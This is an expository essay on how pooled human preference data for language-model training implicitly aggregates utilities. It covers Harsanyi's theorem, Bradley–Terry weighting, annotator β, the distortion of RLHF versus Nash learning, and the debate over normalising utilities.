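The usual argument for adding utilities is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to language models. Suppose that each person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is, and that it treats people symmetrically. Society must then maximise the sum of individual utilities. But multiplying all of one person's utilities by 10 does not change that person's choices, so we cannot tell from those choices which version to add.

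R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which two people could measure their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable if such a thing exists. For example, if an extra dollar always adds the same amount to a person's utility, whatever else that person has, and this holds for everyone, we can express all utilities in dollars.

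For people who rank lotteries by expected utility, requiring a common unit provably leaves essentially three options, plus simple mixtures of them. The first is Harsanyi's sum. The second is *relative utilitarianism*, which scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. The third is Nash welfare, which adds the logarithms of utilities and so ranks options by the product of the utilities. All three count as sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the unit, so requiring a common unit does not determine which one to use.

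Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utilities. Multiplying Tom's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and changes no ranking. However, the ranking does depend on where each person's zero is set. With each person's worst route at zero, A scores 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 and B scores 0 × 1 = 0, so A ranks above B. If Mia's zero is one unit lower, A scores 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 and B scores 1 × 1 = 1, so B ranks above A.

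### What pooled answers add up

Developers of language models usually pool everyone's answers and fit one Bradley–Terry model rather than adding utilities explicitly. The fit determines how much weight each person's utilities get, without anyone choosing the weights. Suppose Mia and Tom compare routes A and B equally often and have the utilities in the first two rows above.

| Mia's β | Tom's β | Mia picks A | Tom picks A | Pooled share for A |
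|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 27.9% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.1% | 13.0% | 43.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 98.2% | 27.9% | 63.0% |
| No errors | No errors | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The utilities are the same in every row, but the winner changes when Tom answers more carefully, because the data then look as they would if he cared twice as much. In the last row, strength of preference has no effect, and whoever supplies more answers determines the winner.

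*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the implicit weighting exactly. The result assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. On average over those questions, a model trained on pooled answers then benefits each person exactly as much as a lottery that draws an annotator at random for every question and gives the response that annotator picks. People who label more questions are drawn more often. As annotators become error-free, the lottery turns into a count of votes on each question.

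This gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that someone whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model always gains by answering as if their preferences were stronger. Tom can do this without misstating which route is better. If he picks B every time instead of 72.1% of the time, the pooled share for A falls from 50.5% to 36.6%. Once everyone answers without errors, nobody can gain by exaggerating further.

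They also fitted preferences for 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Pooled training and maximising the sum of utilities both left some of these people worse off than choosing responses at random would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum utility prevented this but lowered the average. These calculations infer the strength of preferences from how consistently people choose, so the ambiguity in the table affects them too.

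When there are more than two options, the pooled answers may also fail to fit any Bradley–Terry model, even if each person's answers fit one. With β = 4 for both Mia and Tom, the pooled shares are 50.2% for A over B and 69.0% for B over C. A Bradley–Terry model with those shares would give 69.2% for A over C, but the actual pooled share is 56.2%. By the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues, the fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs people compare most often.

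### A separate consistency for each annotator

An obvious repair is to give each annotator j their own inverse temperature:

P(A over B) = σ(β_j[u(A) − u(B)]).

If all annotators share the same utilities, their comparisons can be combined well by giving each annotator a parameter β for how consistently they choose the better option. Suppose one annotator picks A over B 88.1% of the time and another 98.2%. Their log-odds are 2 and 4, so the second annotator's β is twice the first's. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that comparisons of the same pair determine the annotators' β values up to a common scale factor, and determine their absolute values only if the difference in utility between the two options is known. Setting one annotator's β to 1 to fix the scale is therefore harmless. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that a learner that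 knows every β finds the true weights from enough random questions, even if some annotators are much less reliable.

The assumption of shared utilities can be checked. It requires the second annotator's log-odds to be twice the first's on every pair. Mia and Tom don't satisfy it, because they prefer different routes and so their log-odds have opposite signs.

If each person has their own utilities, β_j and u_j appear in the formula only as the product β_j·u_j, so we cannot separate a person's β from their unit of utility. The same is true when a robot has a single user.

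| Model | What unlimited comparisons determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Same utilities, separate β | Ratios of margins, and who is more consistent | One zero and one unit |
| Separate utilities, same β | Everyone's margins on one scale | A zero for each person, and a shared unit if β is unknown |
| Separate utilities, separate β | Ratios of margins within each person | A zero and a unit for each person |

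The middle row appears to make different people's utilities comparable only because it assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Under that assumption, any difference in how consistently people choose counts as a difference in how much the options matter to them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that estimating a person's β requires calibrating against a known reward. A developer could have everyone compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same sum. But this calibrates β across people only if the mistake matters equally to all of them, which is itself a comparison between people. The method also assumes that someone who is careful with sums is equally careful when judging poems. Liu and colleagues consider one fixed β per person too restrictive for that reason, and describe models in which β varies with the type of question. In such models,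 the unit of utility can also be arbitrary for each type of question separately, unless shared features link the types.

### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how badly pooled training can serve people on average in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the worst possible population and an unlimited number of users. A distortion of 2 means the method can deliver as little as half the best achievable average utility.

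When each user compares only one pair of responses, no method can always avoid some loss of average utility. Take β = 4.6, at which a user picks the better of two responses 99% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, the maximum. Suppose 18.7% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks the alternative 61.3% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, so no method can tell A apart from the other responses. If there are many responses, a method will almost certainly pick one of the others, whose average utility is 0.08 instead of A's 0.19.

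The cause is the curve of the logistic function. Close to indifference, each unit of margin moves the choice rate by β/4, or 1.15. A full margin of 1 moves it by only 0.49, so weak preferences count for up to 2.34 times as much per unit as strong ones. This ratio is also the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one answer per user:

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF, the standard training method, with *Nash learning from human feedback*. RLHF fits one reward model to the pooled answers, and direct preference optimisation gives the same result in their analysis. Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other allowed policy, and it does this without fitting a reward model.

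| Method | Distortion at β = 4.6, free choice of policy | Policy must stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | Between 2.34 and 5.50 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method, one answer per user | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when the policy can choose any response, twice that of Nash learning. The gap widens when the policy must stay close to a reference model, because RLHF may then have to choose between responses that people rarely compared with each other. Suppose 4% of users give responses A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 0, and the other 96% give them 0.22, 0 and 1. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference model almost never produces C,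 training settles on B, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for A. When people compare A and B directly, they pick A 70% of the time. At β = 10, a similar population can make the ratio between these average utilities more than 600. If the developer can choose which pairs people compare without restriction, RLHF's distortion is unbounded.

Public leaderboards that fit one Bradley–Terry model to votes have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous language models, another model on the list might be several times more useful on average than the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the choice of pairs can make the ranking much worse. These are worst cases, and the theorems do not establish how much utility real leaderboards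 or training runs lose.

The figures also depend on where zero is. If every utility in the first example were 1 higher, the averages would be 1.19 and 1.08, and the ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1, although no choice would change. A distortion of 2.34 is therefore meaningful only if a utility of 0 actually means no value.

### Asking the same person again

More users do not remove the unavoidable loss, but more answers from each user can. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, keep the assumptions of a known, shared β and utilities between 0 and 1, and let each user compare the same two models d times on the same task. If one model wins W of these comparisons, they estimate the margin as

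(1/β) · (H_W − H_(d−W)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

The estimate stays finite even if the model wins every time, and its average approaches the true margin quickly. With β = 2 and a margin of 1, it averages 0.38 after one answer, 0.94 after ten and 0.99 after twenty. Averaging over many users then removes the random error. Capping each estimate at 1 works much worse, because it cuts off overestimates but not underestimates.

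Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed to rank models whose average utilities differ by at least Δ grows in proportion to ln(1/Δ), whatever the method. One of their algorithms varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average. Even that may be hard to collect. For example, an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average and spread over different questions. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but someone who remembers their first answer may just give it again. It converts choice rates into margins with the same β for everyone, so it corrects for the curve of the logistic function but not for differences in how consistently people choose.

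### Should everyone's range count equally?

Supporters of equal scaling argue that it treats people alike, because under relative utilitarianism moving anyone from their worst option to their best counts the same. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) adds a practical reason: nobody can overshadow others by reporting enormous utilities. Tom could still turn a narrow loss into a tie by reporting 0 instead of 0.05 for route A, but he could not exaggerate further. Several economists have also derived relative utilitarianism from general principles. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) traces this work back to Edi Karni in 1998 and to Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens in 1999.

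The objection to equal scaling is that people often have different amounts at stake. Suppose Mia can get to dialysis on time only by route A, while Tom prefers route B just because it is prettier. Equal scaling gives their utilities the same range. A planner who wants Mia's treatment to count for more has to set the weights directly, which *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls a "non-trivial ethical challenge".

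How this dispute is resolved can change whether a training method is judged to choose the right response. In the example where 18.7% of users value response A at 1 and the rest value the alternatives at 0.1, Gölz and colleagues count A as the best response because the minority has ten times as much at stake. They can do so because they assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 but do not require each person's utilities to span that range. If we stretch everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the alternatives average 0.81 and A averages 0.19, so a method that never picks A makes the right choice.

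In that example, the only evidence that the majority cares less is that its choices are less consistent, but the majority might care just as much and answer carelessly. Absolute labels such as "acceptable" would help only if they meant the same to everyone. Payments would provide a common unit, but ten dollars is a larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Caradonna and Raines show that adding utilities measured in money can rank two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding utilities that are comparable between people.
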